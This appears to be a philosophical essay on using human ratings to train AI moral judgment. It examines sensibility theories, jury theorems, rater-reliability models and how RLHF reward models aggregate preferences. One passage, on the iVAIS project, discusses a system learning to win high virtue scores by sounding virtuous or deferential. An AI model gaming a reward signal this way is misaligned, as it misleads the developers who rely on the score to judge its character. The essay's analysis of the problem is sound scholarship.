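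By this stage her feeling is more specific than it was at the start. People may be angry that a train is late, but they are indignant only if they think somebody has done wrong. Koons objected to convergence theorists that no emotion corresponds to wrongness. McDowell and Wiggins could agree that no emotion we can identify without mentioning wrongs does so, since they think the matching emotion can't be identified that way. Wiggins admits that explaining a property and its matching emotion through each other is circular, but he thinks it can still be informative.

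Pairs can also fall out of use. Few people now seriously criticise a woman's behaviour as unladylike, and the disapproval that went with the word has largely gone too. Women still did the things the word described, but people came to think that those things didn't merit disapproval.

### Parents, children and siblings

McDowell uses the same idea against the view that moral talk projects our feelings on to the world. The term "projection" is now used for what Hume described when he wrote that the mind "spreads itself" on to the external world. Disgust is a plausible case. When rotten meat seems to have a repulsive quality of its own, we may only be mistaking our nausea for something in the meat. This explanation works because we can say what nausea is without mentioning nauseatingness. McDowell argues that every explanation by projection needs a feeling we can identify without mentioning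 the quality it is meant to explain.

McDowell doubts that humour provides a feeling we can identify without already using the idea of the funny. An inclination to laugh won't do, because people also laugh from embarrassment. The feeling would have to be amusement, and perhaps being amused just is finding something funny. McDowell doesn't commit himself to this, but if it is true, we can't explain the funny as a projection of amusement, since we need the idea of the funny to say what amusement is. Simon Blackburn, the best-known defender of projection, had written that moral features are either the parents of our sentiments or their children. McDowell replies that they could be siblings, with neither coming before the other.

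### Judging sensibilities from the inside

If nothing made one sense of humour better than another, general agreement about jokes would be a mere coincidence of tastes, like everyone preferring the same flavour of ice cream. The same goes for morality, so McDowell thinks philosophers have to *earn* the right to call moral judgments true by showing that some responses have better reasons behind them than others.

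Blackburn also thinks that moral truth has to be earned. On his account, we take attitudes to people's sensibilities as well as to their acts. We can criticise a sensibility for being inconsistent or for undermining the cooperation that morality exists to support. McDowell asks where the standards for this criticism are supposed to come from. With humour, for instance, a strict projectivist would have to rank sensibilities by principles that didn't rely on finding anything funny, and it is hard to see what those principles could be. She could point out that a joke is in bad taste, but such jokes can be extremely funny. McDowell would start with what is really funny and why, and use that to judge who has the sharper sense of humour.

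The convergence theorist uses a list of non-moral traits to try to rank moral sensibilities without relying on one. A developer who followed McDowell would instead consider a rater perceptive about cruelty if he saw what was wrong with the dinner-table joke and could explain it well. The rater who vividly imagines the sister's distress and enjoys it would fail this test, however attentive and consistent he was.

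This deals with the cruel panel, but the developer has used her own moral judgment to select the raters, and her judgment may be no better than theirs. McDowell acknowledges that when we rank other people's sense of humour as blunter than ours, we may be passing off our own taste as objective, and they may accuse us of fraud. He denies only that this is bound to happen when we judge from within our own sense of humour.

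McDowell leaves open whether there are moral truths. Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that our moral language no longer marks a real difference between giving people reasons and manipulating them. If MacIntyre is right, McDowell says, we can't claim moral truth in any serious sense. McDowell thinks we can find out whether MacIntyre is right only by using our moral concepts and seeing how much we can still do with them.

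The difference between reasons and manipulation also matters for Carlsmith's novel, which turns its readers into egoists. On McDowell's view, an altruist deciding whether to read it can ask whether the book gives anyone a good reason to stop caring about other people. A converted reader will insist that it does. The two would then have to go through the reasons together, using whatever moral concepts they still shared. McDowell offers no procedure guaranteed to end the argument.

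### Demands for support from outside

Blackburn objects that the no-priority view doesn't explain how moralising, or finding things funny, fits into the world, given the kinds of fact we understand the world to contain. In particular, he asks what entitles someone to say, "If it hadn't been cruel, I wouldn't have thought it was." Repeating that it *was* cruel doesn't answer his question.

McDowell responds that reasons can support such a claim. Suppose the guest who called the mockery cruel would have withdrawn the word on learning that the couple had rehearsed the joke together. Then her verdict depended on something relevant to cruelty, and she can say so without describing a physical process by which cruelty acts on her. Blackburn finds this inadequate because he has already decided that the world contains no values, and McDowell asks what entitles him to decide that before examining which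 moral claims are true. McDowell does not object to explaining why people have morality, and the benefits of social order may well help explain why we teach it to children. But he thinks such an explanation could account for feelings and moral features together, without treating the features as projections of the feelings.

His response shows that Blackburn's demand is optional, but it doesn't distinguish the perceptive guest from a confident bigot, who can also give reasons for his verdicts and may think they are excellent.

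Darwall, Gibbard and Railton's 1992 survey of twentieth-century moral theory, *Toward fin de siècle ethics*, also raised objections to sensibility theories. One defence is that these objections underrate the autonomy of morality, roughly the idea that moral questions need moral answers. This defence doesn't depend on McDowell or Wiggins, because H. A. Prichard and P. F. Strawson had already argued for that autonomy. Prichard held in 1912 that it is a mistake to look for a proof that we ought to do our duty, for example by showing that doing it benefits us. On his view, we come to see that we ought to keep a promise by thinking about the promise. Strawson argued in 1962 that resentment, gratitude and indignation belong to a way of life that needs no justification from outside, although we constantly criticise particular instances of them from within.

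Prichard and Strawson make it reasonable to doubt that merit must rest on something non-moral. But they are most persuasive about morality as a whole, while a developer usually wants to know whether particular raters, with their particular upbringing, have gone wrong about loyalty or privacy. The autonomy of morality implies only that she will need moral reasons to find out.

### The charge of complacency

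In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Blackburn argued that McDowell's view encourages people to be smug. Blackburn divides moral thinking into an input (a non-moral description of the situation) and an output (an attitude towards it). On his view, we can always stop between the two and ask whether the situation deserves the attitude. McDowell thinks of a moral judgment as a single state that both describes a situation and moves us to act. Philosophers call such a state a "besire", a blend of belief and desire.

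Ross and Turner discuss Blackburn's example of a boarding-school bully who teases Jimmy, a shy new boy. We "just see" that the teasing is wrong, but the bully "just sees" that it is fine, and he can answer our objections by saying that we are blind to what he sees. According to Blackburn, the theory gives him a perfect defence. The comparison with colour seems to make this problem worse. When two people disagree about whether a surface is pure green or slightly yellowish, no known physical fact about the surface settles who is right, and each may reasonably stick to what they see.

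Ross and Turner broadly share Blackburn's position, so their defence of McDowell is not partisan. They begin with the most likely case, in which the bully already knows that it is wrong to tease shy people, but other attitudes override this knowledge when he meets Jimmy. A good talking-to may then be enough. If he lacks the right sensibility, he needs training. Blackburn would have to say something very similar. In Blackburn's account, general goals, such as an end to people's suffering, lie between input and output, and a bully without those goals could describe Jimmy's distress accurately and feel nothing about it. On both theories, culture largely produces what the bully lacks, and we would have to try to change him by cultural means.

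They argue that "just seeing" would excuse the bully's closed mind if it gave him access to a reality fixed independently of any sensibility. McDowell doesn't believe there is such a moral reality. He thinks training can help people perceive features they had missed, much as someone can learn to hear jazz as more than noise. The bully therefore can't treat what he sees now as final.

The reply does show that McDowell's view is no worse off than Blackburn's, which has no better way of persuading the bully. It gives less assurance that training will change people for the better, because training could also teach Jimmy's friends to enjoy the teasing. To call the bully's change an improvement and the friends' change a corruption, we need the distinction between better and worse reasons that McDowell hopes to vindicate from within. The analogy with jazz doesn't supply that distinction, since people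 can also learn to appreciate mockery.

### The charge of relativism

If each community refines its own pairs, perhaps each has its own moral truth, and the slaveholders' approval of slavery was merited by their standards. Mackie had used the variation between moral codes as evidence against objective values. Wiggins (2005), in *Objectivity in ethics; two difficulties, two responses*, takes this variation as a challenge to look more closely at ethical thinking's resources for argument. He also denies that relativism follows from morality's human origin. In a passage that Etinson (2022) quotes in *Wiggins on Ethical Objectivity and 'Des Cannibales'*, Wiggins grants that morality is an invention but says it doesn't follow that any invented ethos counts as a morality, or that one is as good as another.

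The history of slavery offers him some support. In 1852 Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, asked an American audience what the Fourth of July could mean to a slave. He appealed to the liberty they were celebrating and to the Christianity they professed. His listeners could follow him by applying their own moral concepts to people they had left out. Pairs therefore have an advantage over a survey of opinion, since a practice can be wrong by a community's own concepts even when most members approve of it.

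It is much less clear that every community has concepts that would lead it away from its worst practices. Etinson interprets Wiggins's defence of objectivity through Sharon Street's constructivism, which holds, roughly, that what we have reason to do depends on what follows from the values we already have. On this view, a person can be badly wrong about what her own values imply. But two people who started from different values might both reason perfectly and never agree. Wiggins can call one of them mistaken, but only from within his own morality. Someone who hoped for a neutral verdict will still call that relativism, and McDowell and Wiggins answer that nobody was ever in a position to give such a verdict.

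### Understanding a concept from the inside

Some philosophers who agree that value depends on sentiment still hope for an outside foundation. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson propose one in *Rational Sentimentalism* (2023). They start with emotions they take to be natural and nearly universal, such as anger and disgust. They use psychology and literary and philosophical accounts of the emotions to say what each emotion is about. Anger, for instance, is about offences. What counts as an offence is an ethical question, but an ethical theory must accept that anger is sometimes fitting, meaning that there is sufficient reason to feel it.

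Yao (2024) argues in *Priorities* that no project of this kind can succeed. She says that nobody can grasp the meaning of a concept such as "shameful" without being inside the practices that give it its point and having absorbed at least some of their values. Someone who tries to justify our use of the concept entirely from outside will lose track of what they were trying to justify.

Yao argues against the book using one of its own examples. Ben is ashamed that his parents were impoverished immigrants. Beth tells him that he shouldn't be, because he can't help who his parents are. D'Arms and Jacobson say that Beth has given the wrong kind of reason, one that doesn't bear on whether the shame is fitting. Yao disagrees, because Beth may be expressing a familiar ethical outlook, on which people should base their self-respect only on what they are responsible for. Someone with that outlook would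 think Ben's background wasn't shameful. Beth could be mistaken, but her reason is relevant, and a theorist who had settled what shame was about before doing any ethics would miss this.

Yao makes a similar point about fine distinctions, such as those between being cross with someone and resenting them, or between feeling guilty and feeling contrite. These distinctions matter to people who live with one another, and Yao sees no reason for anybody to drop them even if a science of emotion has no use for them. *The alchemists* (2025) raises a different doubt about the same book, questioning whether D'Arms and Jacobson can ground certain values in facts about human sentiments while also treating those values as fundamental.

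Yao's premise is strongest for new cases. An outsider could memorise every act that a community has called shameful and still not know whether the next act is shameful, because the acts may have nothing in common except their importance to people with certain concerns. The premise is weaker for understanding in general. Historians seem to understand what "dishonour" meant to duellists, though hardly any of them would fight over an insult. Perhaps they can imagine their way into the practice without sharing its values. Yao requires only that a person partly absorb the community's values, and she notes that her point doesn't depend on McDowell's more extreme idea that only a fully virtuous person really knows what the central moral concepts mean.

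### Ratings as a kind of upbringing

McDowell and Wiggins were writing about people, so applying their view to value learning is an inference. The view suggests a limited use for raters. Parents teach a child the word "cruel" through hundreds of verdicts on particular cases, and she has no other way to begin learning it. Yet their verdicts don't define cruelty. If the teaching goes well, she may tell them at fifteen that the way they talk about a neighbour is cruel, and be right. Ratings could likewise introduce an AI system to a moral practice, but they couldn't define success in it, because a system that reproduced its raters' verdicts perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes.

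But upbringing gives a learner much more than verdicts. The father at the vet's told his daughter why the vet wasn't cruel, and she could have argued with him. A reward model fitted only to choices never receives the raters' reasons, so it has little basis for scoring a new case that differs in exactly the respect that mattered to them. On this view, developers would do well to collect reasons as well as choices, and to let raters respond to one another and revise their verdicts.

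Even then, it is uncertain what the system would have learned. *Second Nature, Phronesis, and Ethical Outlooks* points out that McDowell conflates two results of a successful moral education: practical wisdom, which Aristotle called *phronesis*, and a particular ethical outlook, such as that of a devout Catholic or a secular liberal. Ratings can clearly pass on part of an outlook. If most raters think family loyalty matters more than privacy, the chatbot's advice will reflect that. Practical wisdom would include seeing when loyalty matters less than usual, perhaps because the sister has said she would rather not know.

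Yao's argument raises a further doubt. If grasping "cruel" requires absorbing some of the concerns behind it, a system with no concerns might apply the word as we do in familiar cases but misapply it in others. But Yao was objecting to theorists who try to justify a practice from outside, and she doesn't show how much a learner could pick up from the enormous amount of written moral argument. Testing the system on unfamiliar cases would provide some evidence, if the people judging its answers understood cruelty themselves.

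Suppose the trained system advises silence where most of the raters would tell the sister. If agreement constitutes correctness and these raters are suitable, the system has made an error. On the no-priority view, the developer has to examine the reasons on each side before deciding which answer is right. She shouldn't assume that the system is right and the raters have missed something, because that would give it the bully's defence. But if it turned out that the sister had asked her family to stay out of her marriage, and the raters had overlooked that line, the developer should side with the system and correct the ratings.

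## Ratings as evidence of a standard independent of raters

The developer who corrected the ratings must have used some standard other than the raters' agreement, because most of them had agreed on the wrong advice. Perhaps the advice was bad whatever anyone thought of it, and she found that out by reading the prompt more carefully than they had. On this evidence view, moral ratings are like witness statements. If twenty people say that a driver ran a red light, we should probably believe them, but whether he ran it doesn't depend on what they say.

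Ordinary mistakes give the evidence view only modest support. Suppose only one rater in a hundred had noticed the line in which the sister asked to be left alone. That rater is right to favour silence, but a convergence theorist can agree, since the others would have changed their minds if they had read to the end. The two views disagree about mistakes that people would still make after reading carefully. Human sympathy might be so limited that even calm, fully informed people would go on caring too little about animals. On the evidence view, all of us could then be wrong, whereas a convergence theorist whose suitable raters are human beings would have to say that we weren't.

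Moral progress is also easy to describe on the evidence view. The opponents of slavery were right while they were outnumbered, and later generations came to agree with them partly because more people noticed that slavery was wrong. A convergence theorist can say that opinion moved towards what suitable raters would approve, though few abolitionists would have recognised that as their reason for opposing slavery.

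I think the best argument for the view comes from how raters handle hard cases. A rater who hesitates about the sister thinks about the marriage and what the sister would want. She doesn't try to predict how others will vote, unless she treats their votes as a clue to the right answer. Even Firth's ideal observer, who knows every fact, would have to make up her mind about the case, and she could hardly do that by asking what she was about to approve. So people making moral judgments seem to be aiming at something other than agreement. That doesn't prove an independent standard exists, since astrologers also try to get something right.

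### Condorcet's jury theorem

If ratings are evidence, a developer will want to know how much a hundred of them are worth. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out an answer for votes in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out his assumptions. There are two options, one of them correct. Each voter has the same probability p of choosing it, and p is more than one half. The voters' successes are also independent, so learning that one voter is right tells us nothing about whether another is. For an odd number of voters n,

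P(majority is right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. With three raters who are each right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right 57 per cent of the time, hardly better than one rater alone. With 101 such raters the figure is about 84 per cent, and with 1,001 it is 99.9 per cent. As the panel grows, the share of correct votes settles near 55 per cent and becomes less and less likely to fall below half.

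If raters are slightly worse than chance, the same arithmetic makes the majority less accurate than each rater. When each of the 101 is right 45 per cent of the time, the majority is right only about 16 per cent of the time, and adding more raters lowers that figure further.

We can apply this to the 70 raters who favoured telling the sister. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority is right when it wins by d votes:

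1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ)

Here d is 40. The same votes give odds of about 3,000 to 1 that the majority is right if p is 0.55, and about 3,000 to 1 that it is wrong if p is 0.45. Independent raters who were each right 55 per cent of the time would produce a majority this large in only about one panel in 650. Either these raters are right much more often than that, or much less often, or something influenced many of them to vote the same way.

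The theorem requires a moral fact that is independent of the vote, but not one that is independent of all human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a standard constructed by a society before the vote would suffice. A convergence theorist could therefore treat actual ratings as evidence of what idealised raters would agree on. But she can't apply the theorem to a panel whose own agreement makes an answer correct, because the majority would then be right by definition, and p would measure only how often a rater agrees with the majority.

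### When raters share a mistake

Raters who never speak to one another may still not be independent. They read the same prompt, follow the same guidelines and often grew up with the same ideas about families. If the prompt describes the affair vividly and buries the sister's request, it will mislead many of them at once.

Suppose that 60 per cent of cases are clearly presented, and each rater gets those right 75 per cent of the time. The other 40 per cent are misleading, and each rater gets those right only 25 per cent of the time. Each rater is then right 55 per cent of the time overall. The majority of a panel of 101 will almost always get the clear cases right and the misleading ones wrong, so it will be right about 60 per cent of the time, and so would the majority of a panel of a million. Condorcet's theorem would predict 84 per cent for a panel of 101 raters who are each right 55 per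 cent of the time.

This example is an instance of a later theorem by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, on which a large group does only as well as the circumstances allow. They also explain why it is hard to save Condorcet's optimistic conclusion. When we separate the clear cases from the misleading ones, the raters are independent but less accurate than a coin flip on the misleading cases. They are more accurate than a coin flip across all the cases combined, but then they are no longer independent.

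*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a severe version of this problem in panels of AI models that evaluate other models' outputs. Even with access to gold labels, established methods of combining the verdicts closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panels' accuracy and Condorcet's prediction. People may vary more than language models do, but a developer can't assume that they vary enough.

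McDowell's view gave developers a reason to let raters discuss cases, but discussion has mixed effects on the evidence. It exposes all the raters to the same considerations, so they are more likely to be right or wrong together. It may also let one rater point out the line that the other 99 missed.

### Inferring the right answer from the verdicts

Condorcet gave every rater the same reliability. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a model that estimates each rater's reliability even when nobody knows the right answers. It supposes that each case has one hidden true label, say "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and that each rater reports it with errors of her own. For a share μ of acceptable cases,

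P(verdicts) = μ · P(verdicts | acceptable) + (1 − μ) · P(verdicts | unacceptable)

The raters' errors are independent given the true label, so each conditional probability is a product with one factor per rater. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the usual way of fitting the model. This method estimates each case's probable label from the raters' current reliabilities, re-estimates the reliabilities from those labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

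It may seem surprising that verdicts alone could reveal who is reliable. Take three raters, Ann, Ben and Cal, each of whom is equally accurate on acceptable and unacceptable cases. If Ann is right with probability a and Ben with probability b, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

2 × (their rate of agreement) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Three raters make three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown reliabilities. Suppose Ann agrees with Ben on 58 per cent of cases and with Cal on 58 per cent, while Ben and Cal agree on 52 per cent. These figures fit if Ann is right 90 per cent of the time and the other two are right 60 per cent of the time. If Ben and Cal then call a response acceptable and Ann disagrees, and the two labels are equally common, Ann's verdict has an 80 per cent probability of being correct under the model. The model can therefore be used to identify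 cases where a lone rater is probably right and the majority wrong.

But the equations fit equally well if Ann is right 10 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent. Every label then flips, and the model gives Ben and Cal's verdict an 80 per cent chance of being correct. The verdicts don't favour either solution, so somebody has to assume that the raters tend towards the truth. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that three informative raters are enough to fit the model, but it specifies in advance which of the two solutions to use.

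For many tasks, we can safely assume that a correct label exists independently of the raters, and someone can check that assumption. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve raters: five expert, five mediocre and two who were usually wrong. The Dawid–Skene model was six to seven percentage points more accurate than majority voting at recovering the true labels. The researchers could measure this because they had generated the true labels.

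Nobody can do that for a moral question. If the model were fitted to ratings from a slaveholding society that included one abolitionist, she would contradict the others on case after case, and the model would estimate her reliability as low. Ann's lone verdict counted for so much only because she agreed fairly well with the others elsewhere, so the model would not give the same weight to a rater whose whole outlook is better than everyone else's.

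The single hidden label is also a substantial assumption, because it treats disagreement about the sister as error by one side when both answers might be permissible. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) objects that the model collapses the spread of opinion, which some training methods need. On DICES, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, the fitted raters said "safe" only 50 to 61 per cent of the time when the hidden label was safe. They may have been poor at recognising safe conversations, or many conversations may have no single label. The paper fairly adds that if the model does recover a truer signal, comparing it with the full spread of opinion penalises the model for recovering that signal.

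*Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) applied a variant of the model to moral material, estimating "ground-truth" labels partly from 61,226 annotations that six trained coders made of Reddit comments. The coders identified which moral values a comment expressed, a question that can have an answer whether or not those values are good.

### Filtering intuitions for reliability

A developer who can't tell which raters are reliable might try to improve the conditions in which raters judge. Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024), in *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*, propose starting from moral intuitions, meaning quick, confident judgments of right and wrong. Researchers would collect these in experiments designed to reduce bias. They might warn participants about the effect of wording, ask them to consider the opposite answer, or show them images that contradict a stereotype.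 In the sister's case, they could describe telling her once as "exposing the husband" and once as "being honest with her", and give less weight to verdicts that change with the description.

Researchers must then give reasons for the surviving intuitions by connecting them with principles and evidence, and other people criticise the result. Cecchini and his co-authors don't expect this to remove all disagreement. They leave the choice to politics when two opposed intuitions are both free of detectable bias and supported by good reasons.

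This is a more careful use of ratings than pooling them, but it depends on what counts as bias. Cecchini and colleagues prefer confident intuitions partly because they are stable, but prejudices can be stable too. They define a reliable method as one that leads to AI that contributes to human flourishing, and they justify removing prejudice by appeal to human dignity. They accept that they are assuming some basic moral truths and argue that nobody can avoid doing so. An evidence theorist can accept that, because she uses the assumptions to find out what is right, not to define it. But if the assumptions are mistaken, a better experiment will only apply them more consistently.

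### A score that points towards virtue

The iVAIS project applies a similar idea to training an AI system to have the character of an ideally virtuous agent. A reward model scores each of the system's responses for "virtuosity". One risk is that the system will learn to earn high scores by sounding virtuous. The project's reply is that the score is a directional signal and doesn't define virtue, just as praise guides a child towards honesty without defining honesty. A system that acted humbly only to gain approval would not have acquired the intended character, however well it scored.

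They have described the target clearly, and their account allows for an undeserved high score, but this doesn't show that the score tracks the target. Calling the score a signal of virtue doesn't change which responses raise it. If the reward model scores deference as humility, the system will become deferential. They say that the score need only be right often enough, over sufficiently varied cases, and they treat failures as empirical problems of implementation. But to discover such a failure, someone has to look at a highly scored response and judge that it isn't virtuous.

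In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik complain that the dominant approach in reinforcement learning lets people train agents without examining the quality or suitability of the information they provide. A developer who did examine it could begin with cases she has almost no doubt about, such as torture for fun. She could also check whether learning more facts or hearing objections moves raters' verdicts towards the score. Good results would be a reason to trust the score in similar cases, but a much weaker reason to trust it in a case where it contradicts everyone. The evidence view makes its boldest claim about cases of that kind.

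### Could a system judge better than all its raters?

A system that always reproduced the majority verdict of Condorcet's 101 independent raters would be right more often than any one of them. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) mentions research into whether AI trained on crowdsourced moral judgments could achieve "moral expertise" in roughly this way, but warns that correlated errors can weaken or reverse the majority's advantage.

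The views differ on whether a system can be right when it contradicts all its raters. Suppose every rater approves of parents secretly reading a teenager's messages, and the system says that this is wrong and explains why. If the raters' actual agreement constitutes correctness, the system is mistaken, whatever its explanation. A convergence theorist who defines correctness by what the raters would agree on after reflection can accept that the system is right, but only if they would then agree with it.

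McDowell and Wiggins can say that the system has understood privacy better than its teachers, as a fifteen-year-old may understand cruelty better than her parents. They would expect it to be able to show us this using concepts we share. The difficult case for them is one in which thoughtful people study its explanation for years and still find nothing in it. The system may have noticed something we can't appreciate, or its judgments may no longer be about privacy. The no-priority view seems to favour the second explanation, though it is hard to say how many years of study would justify it.

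The most generous answer the evidence theorist can give is that the system may be right even if no human ever comes to agree. She then has to explain how we could tell a system that has surpassed us from one that has gone badly wrong, since both would contradict everyone.

Recent studies of AI moral reasoning are less relevant to this question than their headline results suggest. *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria, written by philosophers, for a good analysis. Leading models' answers satisfied only about 60 to 75 per cent of the criteria by weight. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) asked models to write the criteria themselves. On 100 cases, the criteria written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points. In a wider comparison of eleven models, the models' criteria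 also had more than twice as many points missing from the philosophers' criteria as the philosophers' had missing from the models'.

Some of those points may be considerations that the philosophers missed. But about four-fifths of the models' advantage came from two categories: epistemic humility, and practical wisdom or framing. These include points such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, and Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that advice about how to reason may not count as a moral consideration. On consequences, harms and benefits, the philosophers had slightly more unique points. GPT-5.4 also helped to decide which points were unique, and its own criteria had the largest advantage. Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, captured 86 per cent of the philosophers' content, which suggests that the test doesn't distinguish good moral reasoners very finely.

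The philosopher Seth Lazar, the second author of that study, thinks that current models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he says that his group tests whether a response is reasonable, meaning well reasoned and within a socially acceptable range. The group doesn't compare responses with independently correct answers. Testing for reasonableness makes sense for a chatbot used by people with many outlooks. But a system that condemned slavery where everybody accepted it would fail, so the test couldn't identify a system whose moral judgment was better than that of everyone around it.

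Another of his group's experiments tests for errors without assuming which answer is correct. The researchers wrote seven versions of a statement, each more appealing than the last. For example, each version might increase the number of people a project helps. They asked a model to choose between each version and a fixed alternative. The model should choose the statement more often as it becomes more appealing, and the best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent on this measure of coherence. If a model chooses helping ten people over the alternative, but the alternative over helping twenty, it has made an error somewhere, whatever the alternative is worth. Passing the test shows much less, because a consistently cruel system could also pass.

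Lazar is also wary of making moral truth the target for very powerful systems. He says that a system built around one demanding conception of the good should terrify anyone who doesn't share it, and he would prefer a system that can justify its actions to the people they affect. This is a reason for caution about using the evidence view, even if the view were true.

### How anyone could know the standard

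The main objection is that the evidence theorist has said only what moral correctness isn't. In the red light case, we know what kind of fact the witnesses are reporting and how they could observe it, and a camera could show that they were mistaken. She needs to give a similar account of how moral facts influence raters. Without one, she has no more reason to set p at 0.55 than at 0.45, and raters might agree for reasons unrelated to moral truth.

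Peter Railton, a philosopher and moral realist, replies to this kind of scepticism in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020). He argues that ethics for AI can't be a matter of sampling opinion, because average opinion two or three centuries ago was different and in some ways worse, and today's could also improve. Asked how we know any moral truths, he answers that nobody can prove from scratch that we know anything, since every proof would rely on something we already took ourselves to know. We trust our ways of weighing evidence because they have served us well in science and technology, and he thinks we should treat moral criticism the same way. It already has recognisable standards, such as giving weight to everyone affected and treating like cases alike, and it helps people cooperate and settle conflicts.

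This deals with the demand for a proof that would satisfy a complete sceptic. But the comparison with science is weaker than it looks. Everyone would agree that a bridge that falls down has failed, but if a society ends a bitter conflict by expelling a minority, whether that solved the problem is itself a moral question. Railton would say that the minority's interests count equally, which is surely right, but he is then using one part of morality to test another. He could fairly respond that scientists also use some observations to test others. The disagreement is over whether moral judgments can ever be tested against anything besides other moral judgments. Railton's best candidate is how people's lives go under different rules, which raters can observe but don't control.

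He also says that pragmatists, Kantians and constructivists could accept most of his argument. That makes the argument a more persuasive defence of moral criticism but a less useful defence of realism. We may be entitled to correct our raters even if we don't know whether our standard is independent of every human response.

Railton admits that his own moral views may well be wrong, so he advises developers to build systems that act, as far as possible, in ways that well-supported moral theories agree on. Such a system could still contradict popular opinion, as most moral theories would have done about slavery. It would help less in the sister's case, because the theories may disagree about whether her interest in knowing outweighs her wish to be left alone.

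## Pooled preferences as the target, and the authority of raters

A developer can't wait for moral theories to agree about the sister, but can train the chatbot on what raters prefer, release it, and fix whatever goes wrong. Many developers do roughly this, and there is a serious case for doing it without any theory of moral truth.

### Improving without an ideal

Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, takes his defence from political philosophy. John Rawls thought we should work out what a perfectly just society would be before asking how to improve the societies we have. Amartya Sen and others replied that we can see that one policy is less unjust than another without knowing what perfect justice is. Pattison thinks training on human feedback works in Sen's way, because a rater only has to decide which of two responses is less harmful. Developers also patch failures found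 after release, such as a chatbot helping users hurt themselves, and they write most of their policies as lists of things to avoid.

He adds that aiming at an ideal can backfire. In a perfectly just world nobody's race would affect a decision about them, so some developers left race out of the data their systems used. But names and postcodes still indicated race, and without a record of it the developers found it harder to detect and correct the remaining discrimination.

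Philosophers who favour ideals reply that a long series of small improvements might leave a chatbot stuck at a mediocre standard, just as someone who always walks uphill may end up on a small hill and never reach the mountain. Pattison answers that AI will change society, and the ideal along with it, so a target fixed today may soon be the wrong one. He also compares developers to people climbing out of a pit, who have many routes out and don't need to know where the highest mountain is.

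The image of a pit suits hate speech and help with violent crime, which almost everyone recognises as bad. It suits the sister's case less well, because the raters disagree about which response is harmful. Suppose the developers retrain the chatbot after complaints that it breaks up marriages, and again after complaints that it covers up affairs. After both corrections, it may be no better than when they started. Pattison accepts that ideals may be useful in deep moral conflicts of this kind, and also when developers want a system to promote people's wellbeing as well as avoid harm.

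### Fairness under disagreement

Pattison's argument shows that pooling preferences is workable. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that people's views should count even if they have no special insight into morality, because a developer who builds her own convictions into a system that millions of people use imposes them on everyone who disagrees. Gabriel therefore thinks the main task is to find fair principles that people could endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to identify the true ones. A user might think the chatbot's advice about her sister was mistaken and still have no complaint about how the developers arrived at it.

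This is a good reason to consult people, but it doesn't show that pooling their ratings is fair. Gabriel himself denies that a system can become ethical just by learning from people's choices, because people can choose badly. Somebody still has to decide whose choices to collect, and whether to include a sociopath's. He also doubts that developers can settle on a training method now and add whatever values they like later. Reinforcement learning maximises a total, much as a utilitarian does, so it may be hard to make a system trained this way respect rights that are supposed to hold even when violating them would increase the total.

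Whether pooling is fair depends partly on how it handles disagreement, and the arithmetic there is surprising.

### What pooling computes

When raters compare only two responses, the one that most of them prefer gets the higher reward. This can fail with three. Suppose the chatbot could give the user any of these pieces of advice:

- A: tell your sister.
- B: press her husband to confess.
- C: say nothing.

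Of a hundred raters, 55 rank the responses A, B, C because they think the sister should know as soon as possible. The other 45 rank them B, C, A because they think the news must come from the husband or not at all. The table gives the percentage of raters who prefer the response in each row to the one in each column.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 55 | 55 | 55 |
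| **B** | 45 | – | 100 | 72.5 |
| **C** | 45 | 0 | – | 22.5 |

Raters prefer A to each of its rivals by 55 to 45. But a reward model fitted to equally sampled pairs ranks B first, because B has the highest average win rate.

The Borda count is a voting method that ranks options by their average win rate. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that applies voting theory to AI training. It includes a proof that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by Borda count if it has unlimited comparisons and can assign any reward to each response. The mathematics goes back to work on tournaments in the 1920s. Siththaranjan and co-authors restated it in 2023 for RLHF, where the training data usually leave out whatever made raters choose differently.

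The proof is short. Raising a response's reward r raises the model's predictions of how often it will beat its rivals. The fit is best when, for every response y,

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over its rivals z = the average rate at which y actually beat them

A response that won more often on average must therefore have a higher reward. If we set A's reward at 0, the best fit for our hundred raters gives B about 0.53 and C about −0.99. The model then predicts that B will beat A 63 per cent of the time, but only 45 per cent of the raters prefer B. It also underestimates how often B beats C, and the two errors cancel in B's average win rate.

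Training can then magnify this small lead. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give any of the three answers and the weight τ on the drift penalty is 0.1, it will end up giving B about 200 times as often as A, although most raters thought the user should tell her sister.

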